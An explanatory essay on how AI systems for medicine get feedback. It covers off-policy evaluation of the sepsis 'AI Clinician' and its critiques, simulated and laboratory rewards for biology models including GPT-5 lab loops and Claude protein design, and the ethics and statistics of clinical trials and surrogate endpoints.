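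*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned from 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, they used 48 measurements to place the patient in one of 750 groups, called states. Each treatment combined one of five fluid dose levels with one of five vasopressor dose levels, giving 25 possible treatments. The researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, then calculated which treatment in each state led to the highest expected reward. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

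The researchers then tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to other intensive care units, using death in hospital as the outcome. They estimated an average reward of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The AI Clinician would have given less fluid than the doctors did and kept patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

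A rough calculation suggests that the estimate of 84.5 is too high. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died, which would give an average reward of 100 × (1 − 2 × 0.164) ≈ 67 without discounting. The doctors' figure was lower because the researchers discounted the final reward by 1% for every step before it. If the same discount applied to the AI Clinician, an average reward of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died. The implied death rate would be higher if the estimate relied on patients with short stays, but the estimate would then provide little evidence about other patients.

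### Estimating a policy that nobody followed

The estimate of 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a new policy would do from records of decisions made by someone else. Komorowski and colleagues used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have done:

weight of a record = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the recorded treatment ÷ doctors' probability of it)

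estimated value = average of (weight × reward)

Suppose there is only one treatment decision, and doctors give a drug to 20% of similar patients while the new policy would give it to 60%. Each record of a patient who received the drug counts three times (0.6 ÷ 0.2), and every other record counts half (0.4 ÷ 0.8). The doctors' probabilities have to be estimated, because nobody records how likely a doctor was to choose each option. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) compares four ways of modelling these probabilities for sepsis.

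When treatment takes many steps, most records become useless. If the new policy always chooses one treatment in each state, a record in which the doctor chose differently even once has a weight of zero. Suppose doctors match the new policy half the time at each of ten steps. Then only (1/2)¹⁰ of the records, or 1 in 1,024, will match throughout, which is roughly 17 of 17,000. If a fifth of such patients die, an estimate of the death rate from 17 records has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Stays in the AI Clinician's data averaged 14.4 steps, and at 14 steps only about one of the 17,000 records would match.

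Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of exactly zero by assuming that the AI Clinician would choose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments 1% of the time. This keeps every record in the calculation, but a single mismatch still usually makes a record's weight tiny.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the problem on sepsis patients from the same Boston database. (Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors.) Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received treatment that matched a learned policy throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 records.

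Statisticians have ways to make the estimates less erratic. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the total weight, which adds some bias. Statisticians can also predict a policy's results with a model of how patients respond, but when Gottesman and colleagues did this, the predicted rewards were so high that they implied no deaths. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that "doubly robust" methods, which combine such a model with importance sampling, still depend on how many records have substantial weight.

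Shorter steps would let a policy react faster, and Komorowski and colleagues later conceded that their four-hour steps were coarse. But cutting the steps to one hour would raise the number in 72 hours from 18 to 72, and each extra step is another chance for the policy's choice to differ from the recorded treatment. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines step length.

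### When the sickest patients get the strongest treatment

More records would increase the number of matches, but they would not remove confounding. A confounder is something that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In sepsis, the most obvious one is how ill the patient is, as in this invented example:

| Deaths | Stronger treatment | Weaker treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
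| Less ill patients | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The stronger treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. Yet patients who received it died almost twice as often overall, because doctors gave it mainly to the severely ill. If everyone received the weaker treatment, 30% of patients would die. If researchers ignored severity, importance sampling would predict only 18%, making the weaker treatment look better than the doctors' mixture of treatments, under which 25.5% died.

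Researchers can correct for severity by comparing patients who were equally ill, as long as the records show how ill each patient was. But a doctor may also react to something nobody writes down, such as how grey a patient looks. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that the records include every confounder, so researchers must use medical knowledge to judge this.

Sorting patients into states can also lose information. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted the patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. Most of the recommendations therefore depended on an arbitrary starting point.

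### The case against the AI Clinician

One way to test an evaluation method is to have it score a terrible policy. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors to anyone with sepsis, and under one form of weighted importance sampling it scored best. The only records that matched it came from patients who had needed neither treatment, and most of them survived.

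In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter, Josef and colleagues found that a policy of never treating anyone scored higher than the doctors did in most of their estimates. They also suggested that the learning method could favour dangerous treatments for the sickest patients, as *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) explains. Many of these patients die on the usual treatments, which therefore earn reliably low rewards, while a rare treatment can look better because a few patients happened to survive on it. Gottesman and colleagues had also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill.

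The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the estimate for never treating covered only the healthiest patients, but argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so their results could not show whether the original results were reproducible.

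Both points are fair, but the reply doesn't establish that the AI Clinician's own estimate was sound. The developers checked their model of patients by simulating the doctors' treatment, and it predicted a death rate of 22.47%, close to the 22.5% in the records. This check doesn't test the model's predictions for treatments the doctors seldom chose. The developers had excluded very rare treatments, but in 237 of the 750 states, doctors had still chosen the recommended treatment no more than 5% of the time. At 5% per step, only one record in 400 would match the recommendations for two steps in a row.

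Komorowski and colleagues also reported that patients whose doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations were the least likely to die. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced those recommendations with random doses or with no treatment at all. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so the patients whose doses are far from a low recommendation are mostly the sickest.

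In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. They had presented it as a demonstration that needed testing in real time. Some later researchers stopped using off-policy evaluation for sepsis. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) rejects it because a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients could get a misleadingly high score.

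### What makes the estimates more reliable

Cautious policies, which differ only slightly from current practice, are easier to evaluate. If doctors match a new policy 90% of the time at each of ten steps, about 35% of records match it throughout, or about 5,900 of 17,000. Gottesman and colleagues consider it reasonable to limit policies to such small differences, since researchers can use records to find which of the doctors' existing decisions worked best, but not to discover an excellent treatment that no one has tried.

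A system can also leave some patients to the doctors. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) used a learned policy only for patients of medium severity, whose treatment varied the most. With one estimation method, the value of this combination was 12.1, compared with 10.2 for using the doctors' policy for all patients. With another, the values were 9.35 and 9.36, so the apparent benefit may come from the choice of estimation method.

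Experts can supply some of the missing information. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) adds estimates of what would have happened under treatments a patient did not receive. In a sepsis simulator with 1,000 patient histories, perfect estimates raised the effective number of histories to 994. Real doctors would have to guess, and they can share a mistaken belief, as they did about drugs for extra heartbeats. Expert review is more reliable for catching obvious errors, such as a policy that withholds treatment from the sickest patients.

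Seeing a model's advice may also change doctors' decisions even when they don't follow it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) study such effects in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Any such influence would enter the records that later models learn from.

The most informative check on an estimate from records is a randomized trial of the same question. In 2023, the RCT-DUPLICATE project reported an attempt to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials from insurance records. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82 overall and 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records could imitate most closely. Records can therefore answer some questions well, but these trials mostly compared one drug with another, which is much simpler than choosing doses every four hours.

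CLOVERS, a trial published in 2023, tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. Doctors randomly assigned 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to receive either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial did not test the AI Clinician's individual doses, but its results showed no sign of a benefit nearly as large as the one estimated from the records.

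The OVISS study, published in 2025, used reinforcement learning for a narrower decision, which was when patients with septic shock should start vasopressin as an additional vasopressor. The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients and tested it on the records of 10,217 others from 227 hospitals. The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

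That benefit is more believable than the AI Clinician's, and a policy that only decides when to start a drug has far more matching records. But the comparison is still between patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy and patients whose doctors did not. Those doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for their choices, and adjustment cannot remove the effect of those reasons.

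## Can simulations and automated laboratories give faster feedback?

Hospital records contain little about treatments that doctors have never tried. To learn about a new one, researchers normally have to run an experiment, which can take weeks. A computer model can sometimes predict the result within seconds, and robots can run thousands of real experiments at the same time. Both give an AI model feedback far sooner than treating patients would. But the prediction may be wrong, and an experiment in a dish leaves out most of the body.

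### Predicting how a cell responds

Many drugs work by changing how active certain genes are in a cell. In a perturbation experiment, researchers turn a gene up or down and measure the activity of all the others. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so researchers who change two at once have roughly 200 million possible pairs to test, and the results differ between types of cell. They can't test them all, so they train cell models on the experiments they have and use the models to predict the rest.

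Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained one of these models, State, on data from nearly 170 million cells. Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) describes several groups that hope to link models of DNA, proteins, cells and tissues into one simulator.

In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization, used a cell model to reward a small Qwen model during training. The Qwen model answered questions such as whether turning down the gene AARS in a line of liver cancer cells would change the activity of another gene, ATAD2B. It reasoned in writing and answered yes or no four times per question, and GRPO compared the attempts. If an experiment had already settled the question, a correct answer could receive 1 and a wrong one 0. Otherwise, the reward was the probability the cell model assigned to the answer.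 If the cell model put the chance of a change at 70%, "yes" scored 0.7 and "no" scored 0.3.

The cell model was a tiny two-layer network. In the main set-up, it learned from experiments on three cell lines and predicted the results for a fourth. The simulated rewards therefore still came from laboratory data, but from other cell lines.

| Reward during training | Real effects found | False alarms | F1 score |
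|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen model) | 53% | 48.5% | 0.231 |
| Cell model's predictions | 81% | 9.8% | 0.669 |
| Experimental results | 83% | 6.1% | 0.750 |

The F1 score combines the share of real effects that the model finds with the share of its claimed effects that are real. The model learned a great deal from simulated rewards. Istrate and colleagues call the result comparable to training on experiments. That is fair for finding real effects but too favorable for false alarms, which were about 60% more common with simulated rewards. A laboratory that followed up every effect the model predicted would therefore waste more experiments.

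Errors in the cell model could explain the gap, but so could a difference in the training data. The model trained on experiments had seen results from all four cell lines, including the one it was being tested on. When the researchers withheld that line from training, its F1 score fell by about 5 points, more than half of the 8-point gap.

GRPO also makes these soft rewards less soft than they look. If two of the four attempts say yes and two say no, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 whether the rewards are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.51 and 0.49. A near coin toss then counts as much as a confident prediction. (The policy also earned small rewards for correct formatting and for mentioning the genes, which blur this effect when the attempts differ in those respects.)

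### When simple arithmetic predicts better

A simulated reward is only useful if the simulator is accurate, and researchers disagree about how good the large cell models are. In 2023, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced a model that could predict the effect of altering a gene that had not been altered in its training data, and reported that it outperformed the alternatives, including one that always predicted no change.

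Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested GEARS and six other models against better simple methods. Five of the seven were foundation models, large networks that had already learned from data on many cells. The first test used an experiment in which researchers had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models could learn from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other 62 pairs. The simple method used only the single genes:

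predicted activity = activity with gene A altered + activity with gene B altered − activity in unaltered cells

The activities are on a logarithmic scale. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this sum.

The sum assumes that two genes never interact, so a complex model should have an advantage where they do. In about 4% of the measurements, the pair had an effect that the single genes did not explain, but none of the models found these interactions better than a method that always predicted no change. The models rarely predicted synergy, a combined effect larger than the sum, and were seldom right when they did.

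The researchers also tested predictions for genes that had not been altered in the training experiments. No deep-learning model consistently beat an even simpler method, which always predicted the average result of those experiments. The best predictions came from a simple linear model that had learned from perturbation experiments on a different cell line, so suitable training data helped more than a larger network.

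Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues were careful in their comparison. They asked the models' developers to check the code, and when one team's correction made its model do worse, they reported the original version's results. They used only four datasets, but other groups reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple method beat the leading deep-learning models, and *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets.

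The main objection to these tests is that they may measure the wrong thing. An average error over 1,000 genes can hide whether a model finds the few genes that matter for a particular drug. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* again favored a simple method on four datasets, although it tested predictions of how a new group of cells would respond to a known stimulus.

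These studies show that a large, expensive cell model can be a poor source of rewards. They do not refute the results for rBio, which answered yes-or-no questions and scored well above GEARS on them.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Suppose that altering a gene has an effect, but the cell model puts the chance at 30%. A correct "yes" gets a reward of 0.3 and a wrong "no" gets 0.7, so training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. More attempts cannot correct this, because the cell model gives the same prediction every time. As with other faulty checks, errors are most harmful when they follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

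The comparisons with simple methods revealed two such patterns. Several cell models predicted nearly the same response whichever gene the researchers altered. A policy trained on their predictions could get a high reward by learning which genes usually change and ignoring which gene was altered, much as models answered questions about medical images without using the image. The models also seldom predicted synergy. A researcher might look for two genes that must both be switched off to kill a cancer cell, and a policy rewarded by one of these simulators would learn to answer that no such pair exists.

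The danger grows when a policy designs something and the simulator scores it. The highest-scoring designs include good ones and ones the simulator overrates, and further training reinforces both.

Reading the policy's reasoning may not expose the problem. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) examined BioReason, a model that reasons about DNA mutations and their links to disease. Even after reinforcement learning, its reasoning named the correct DNA letter for only 7.2% of the mutations that replace letters. The study did not examine rBio's reasoning, but a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a model has used the biology in the question. Finding where a simulator is wrong requires new experiments.

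### A laboratory loop with GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. OpenAI tried to speed up iteration with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs a robotic laboratory in Boston. Their task was to make a protein more cheaply without living cells. In cell-free synthesis, researchers break open bacteria and mix the contents with DNA for the protein and ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids. The cells' machinery then makes the protein.

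As Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, explain, the test protein was a fluorescent one, so its brightness showed how much the mixture had made. Each round went as follows:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes, with four copies of each.
2. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out.
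3. Robots mixed the ingredients, 20 microlitres per well, and usually kept the plate at 30°C for 20 hours.
4. An instrument measured the brightness of each well, and software converted it into an amount of protein.
5. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next plates.

The team completed six rounds in six months.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | New in this round |
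|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without results or example recipes; staff reformulated ingredients that the robots dispensed unreliably |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better cell extract and DNA, internet access, analysis software and the best published recipe |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change in method |
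| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric by human experts for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

(The published total is 29,527 recipes, slightly more than these rounds add up to.)

The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and made 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues took the published recipe's results from the paper that reported it, so some of the improvement may be due to differences between the laboratories.

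Part of the saving also came from choices that GPT-5 did not make. A litre of the older mixture cost $1,676, and a litre of the new one cost about $1,283 ($422 per gram × 3.04 grams per litre). Cell extract and DNA made up most of the older cost, and everything else came to about $143. So at least $250 of the $393 saving per litre must have come from using less extract and DNA, and the researchers had fixed both amounts for every recipe. GPT-5 found ingredients that produced more protein despite the smaller amounts. The improved extract and DNA may also have helped increase production, but they were introduced in round 4 together with the new software and the published recipe, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

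Between rounds, people did much more than prepare, load and unload materials, as the table shows, and Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' instructions. Smith and colleagues write that people mostly just did those three tasks, but that is true only of running a plate.

Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the fixed amount of a basic ingredient to make room for others, which made the mixture too large. The researchers added a rule to the checking program to prevent this. In a laboratory that works only with mixtures of chemicals, a loophole like this wastes a plate but doesn't injure anyone.

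Even this check was a proxy. The best results came from small tubes that staff filled by hand and that let in more oxygen than the wells did. Of the six finalists, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes made the least protein in the wells. When the team used one of the finalists to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared clearly on a standard laboratory test, though a more sensitive test detected nine. A policy rewarded for the brightness of one protein in one kind of well would partly learn what works for that protein and that well.

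The six rounds produced far less feedback than software can. R1-Zero made 512 attempts per training step, so 29,527 recipes would cover about 58 of its 10,400 steps. GPT-5 needed fewer attempts because it started with a good knowledge of chemistry and could interpret the results. Incubation took up only a small part of the six months, so better organization could speed up the loop. But even a round every two days would allow only about 90 rounds in six months.

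### Designing proteins that bind

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that combined simulation with laboratory testing. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview to design binders, which are small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding to a target and blocking or activating it.

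The researchers chose 16 targets and wrote a 16,000-word guide to running a design project, but left Claude to decide where on each target to bind and what the binder should look like. Claude used specialized models to generate proteins and others to predict how each design and its target would fold together. It scored the designs by the confidence of those predictions, revised the most promising ones and, after 24 to 48 hours, delivered a ranked list of 30 per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or how it had ranked them.

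One target clumped together during testing and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of those targets had at least one design that bound. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10% to 15% as the typical rate for current design projects. However, no human experts worked on the same targets with the same tools and budget, and Claude's reading material included results from earlier competitions on four of the targets.

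The computed scores were useful for choosing among designs for one target. Claude's first choice bound 49% of the time, compared with 28% for all designs on the same lists. The scores were much less useful for predicting which targets would fail. Designs for VEGF-A, a protein that promotes the growth of blood vessels, had a median score of 0.72, and 54 of 90 bound. Designs for a bacterial protein called MBP scored almost as well, with a median between 0.68 and 0.70, but none of the 90 bound. A policy trained only on the scores would have received nearly the same reward for MBP designs as for VEGF-A designs.

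The experiment tested only a single pass, because the laboratory results did not go back to Claude for another round. Feeding them back could work well for many targets. At a hit rate of 27%, a group of eight designs would contain at least one binder about 92% of the time, so GRPO would usually have a success to reinforce. For MBP, all 90 attempts failed, so GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce. Each round would also be slow, since Anthropic says laboratory testing still takes weeks.

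Binding measurements can be wrong. The two laboratories' initial results disagreed for 11% of the designs they both measured, so Shanehsazzadeh used a set of rules to combine them. Repeating the measurements can reduce such errors, but even a perfect measurement would show only that the protein binds. Nobody tested whether any of the designs changed what its target does.

### From the dish to the patient

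Laboratories can answer several questions about a possible drug quickly enough to support repeated trial and checking.

| Question | Laboratory check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone make it? | Measure the yield | Whether a factory can make it reliably |
| Does it reach its target? | Measure binding | Whether it gets there in the body and helps once it does |
| Does it poison cells? | Count the cells that survive | Whether it harms organs or causes damage years later |

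A dish of cells has no liver to break down the drug, no complete immune system and no symptoms to relieve. The test is also too short to detect a cancer that would take decades to develop. Researchers can add some of what is missing, for example by growing several types of cell together, but each addition is another simplified model of the body.

TGN1412, an antibody that binds to a protein called CD28 on immune cells, passed its laboratory and animal tests. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received it in the first human trial, at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours, all six had a violent immune reaction, and their organs began to fail. They survived after intensive care. The antibody had bound to its target as intended. Researchers later found that some of the types of immune cell that reacted in people lack CD28 in that monkey species.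 Tests on human cells had missed the danger because the antibody floated freely in the dish. When researchers fixed it to a surface, the cells reacted. Developers can now run that test on similar drugs, but researchers discovered the need for it only after the trial had injured six people.

Animal tests catch many dangers. In 2000, Olson and colleagues studied 150 drugs that had proved toxic to people and found that animal tests had shown a related harm for 71% of them. Evidence of benefit in animals is harder to apply to people. Ineichen and colleagues reported in 2024 that of 367 treatments tested in animals, half were studied in people, 40% reached a randomized trial and 5% were approved. Some of the others may have been dropped for lack of money or time, so the 5% understates how often a benefit in animals is real. When treatments were studied in people, the results agreed with positive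 animal results 86% of the time. But early human studies are often small, and a promising result may not hold up in a larger trial. This helps explain why about nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 are never approved.

Faster design therefore removes only a small part of the wait. DeepTech cites an estimate of 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval. Cutting three months of design work to two days would shorten a ten-year process by about 2.5%. The larger gain would come from designs that fail less often in people, but neither binding nor protein yield directly measures that failure rate.

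Rentosertib has advanced further in clinical trials than most drugs that AI helped create. Insilico Medicine used AI to find its target and design the molecule, which is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. DeepTech reports early signs of benefit in a phase 2 trial published in 2025, but the trial had only 71 patients, 16 of whom dropped out, and treatment lasted 12 weeks. A phase 3 trial began in July 2026.

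## How can the outcomes of real patients be used as feedback?

A phase 3 trial like rentosertib's can show whether people who receive a treatment fare better than they would have without it, which laboratory tests cannot. Such trials are slow, and ethics limits how researchers may run them. Once a treatment or an AI tool is in ordinary use, patients' outcomes provide more feedback, which costs less to collect but is harder to interpret.

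### What researchers may try on people

A randomized trial assigns treatments by chance alone, so severely ill patients end up in each group in similar proportions, as do patients with any other characteristic, including characteristics that nobody recorded. Comparisons based on hospital records are not protected from confounding in this way. This is why one randomized trial, RTOG 0617, could outweigh several earlier studies that favoured a higher radiation dose for lung cancer.

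Random assignment uses patients partly as a means of learning, so researchers need their informed consent. Researchers must explain the risks and alternatives, and patients may refuse or withdraw at any time. There must also be real uncertainty about which treatment is better. In 1987, the philosopher Benjamin Freedman defined this uncertainty, which he called clinical equipoise, as honest disagreement among experts. A doctor with a hunch about which treatment is better may still take part, since other informed doctors favor the alternative. But nobody may assign patients to a treatment that experts agree is worse.

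In a trial, researchers can test only treatments that some experts would defend, and they have to stop once the evidence settles the question. These limits rule out much of what a model does in training, where it keeps trying some actions that have usually failed.

An independent monitoring board usually reviews the results at planned intervals to decide whether that point has come. Each review is another chance for a false positive. If a board looked five times and stopped whenever p fell below 0.05, a useless treatment would appear to make a difference about 14% of the time. One common rule therefore requires p below about 0.000005 at the first of five reviews and about 0.04 at the last. Boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping when the new treatment seems harmful or has little chance of proving better. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it, because good luck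 makes stopping more likely. If a developer used their results as rewards, the rewards would partly reflect that luck.

### When a surrogate endpoint is valid

A surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement used in place of the final outcome, can shorten the wait for feedback, but only if treatments that improve it also improve patients' outcomes. A measurement can predict the outcome without meeting this condition. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, but the two drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) suppressed them and more than doubled deaths.

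CAST began enrolling patients in 1987. Only patients who had responded to a drug entered the main comparison, so treatment had already succeeded in all of them by the surrogate measure. The organizers thought harm so unlikely that they originally planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. They stopped both drugs in April 1989. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until 1991, when that drug also proved harmful early in treatment.

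The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate in 1989. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing the treatment should add nothing:

probability of outcome, given surrogate and treatment = probability of outcome, given surrogate

The count of extra beats failed this condition in CAST because the drugs affected the heart in ways that the count did not capture. Few surrogates meet the condition exactly, so researchers usually check across many trials whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. In 2020, Black and colleagues did this for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, using 23 trials with 91,779 participants. Differences in how much the drugs raised hip bone density explained about 73% of the variation in their effect on spine fractures, but only 41% for hip fractures.

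Even a surrogate with such support can fail for a new kind of drug. In a 1990 trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, fluoride raised spinal bone density by 35%. But the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo, apparently because the new bone was dense but weak. Rewarding a model for increases in bone density would have encouraged it to choose fluoride.

### Could a trial take one year?

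In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that trials will become much faster as AI designs better drugs: "let's say, they will take one year". Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to succeed, but researchers still have to recruit patients, follow them and satisfy regulators, and side effects still take time to appear.

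Osteoporosis is a good test of the argument because developers can already predict fairly well which drugs will work. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and they respond similarly to drugs. Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet the trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are infrequent and have many causes. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Asimov Press attributes this to the cost of trials, though cheap older drugs that already work probably discourage investors too.

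Amodei's suggestion is more plausible for treatments with large effects on events that happen soon. A trial needs fewer patients to detect a larger effect, as in the vaccine calculations. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial took 114 days from its start to its final efficacy count. A one-year trial could not detect an injury that appears in the third year, however good the drug is.

The time a trial takes also affects which diseases attract investment. Asimov Press cites a 2015 finding that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. Regulators accept short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours. Faster AI design could widen that funding gap by producing more candidates for diseases that are quick to test. Asimov Press is more hopeful about small early trials, which quickly show researchers how a drug behaves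 in people. Current models learn mostly from cells and animals, and they need data from people before their predictions can be expected to approach certainty.

### RECOVERY and trials that adapt

Trials can be much faster than usual when the institutions are ready. The British RECOVERY trial enrolled its first hospital patient with COVID-19 on March 19, 2020, nine days after the researchers drafted the protocol. On June 16, 89 days after that first enrollment, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths.

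RECOVERY was a platform trial, a design that lets researchers add and drop treatments within one ongoing trial, so several treatments can share a comparison group. Busy hospital staff filled in short forms, and the researchers learned about most deaths from existing health records.

| Treatment in RECOVERY | Patients assigned to it | Died within 28 days | Died with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | 2,104 | 22.9% | 25.7% |
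| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir | 1,616 | 23% | 22% |
| Convalescent plasma | 5,795 | 24% | 24% |
| Tocilizumab | 2,022 | 31% | 35% |

Three of these five treatments did not reduce deaths, although doctors had plausible reasons to try all of them. One programme gave more than 90,000 Americans convalescent plasma, which contains antibodies from people who have recovered. The programme had no randomized comparison group, so it could not establish whether plasma saved lives.

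The average result for dexamethasone also hides large differences between groups of patients. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Among patients who needed no oxygen, 17.8% died with it and 14.0% without it. The latter difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to treat such patients with the drug. RECOVERY was fast because COVID-19 was common, deaths came within weeks and the drugs already existed. Better organization could speed up other trials, but trials that measure fractures would still have to wait for them to occur.

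An adaptive trial changes as it runs, according to rules its organizers set in advance. The version most like reinforcement learning assigns more new patients to whichever treatment is doing better. Doctors in Michigan tried this with newborns whose lungs were failing, in a study published in 1985. They compared usual care with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Each survival raised the chance that the next baby would receive the same treatment, and each death lowered it. The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received usual care and died. The next ten received ECMO and survived.

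The rule spared babies what looked like the worse treatment, but it left only one baby in the comparison group, and many doctors were unconvinced. In a later British trial with equal groups, 30 of 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to usual care. This evidence was far stronger, but getting it meant assigning about half the babies to the treatment with the higher death rate. Modern adaptive trials usually keep a larger comparison group, which gives up some of the benefit to current patients for a more reliable answer.

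### A cure that nobody understands

Researchers can test a treatment in a trial without knowing how it works. The mathematician Terence Tao raised a related issue in a lecture at Caltech in October 2026, when AI was solving many open problems in his field. He said that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was "actively harmful" to the long-term health of mathematics, as reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. He sees solving problems as a means to broader ends.

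Tao also drew an analogy with cancer. In a critical post that month, the oncologist Vinay Prasad paraphrases him as arguing that patients offered a cure devised by AI would want to know that a human cancer expert understood it. Prasad objects that doctors already use drugs they don't fully understand. They still debate how docetaxel works in prostate cancer, and no theory fully explains where ibrutinib works and where it fails. He writes that every cancer patient would want a drug that passed a phase 3 trial, even if no one could explain it.

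Prasad is right that a sound trial is better evidence of benefit than an explanation, though "every" is surely too strong. There was a convincing explanation for why the drugs tested in CAST should work, but they killed people. Knowing how a drug works is still useful after a positive trial, because the trial directly covers only patients like those who took part. It helps a doctor make a better guess about how the drug will affect a patient with kidney failure, or whether it will interact with another drug.

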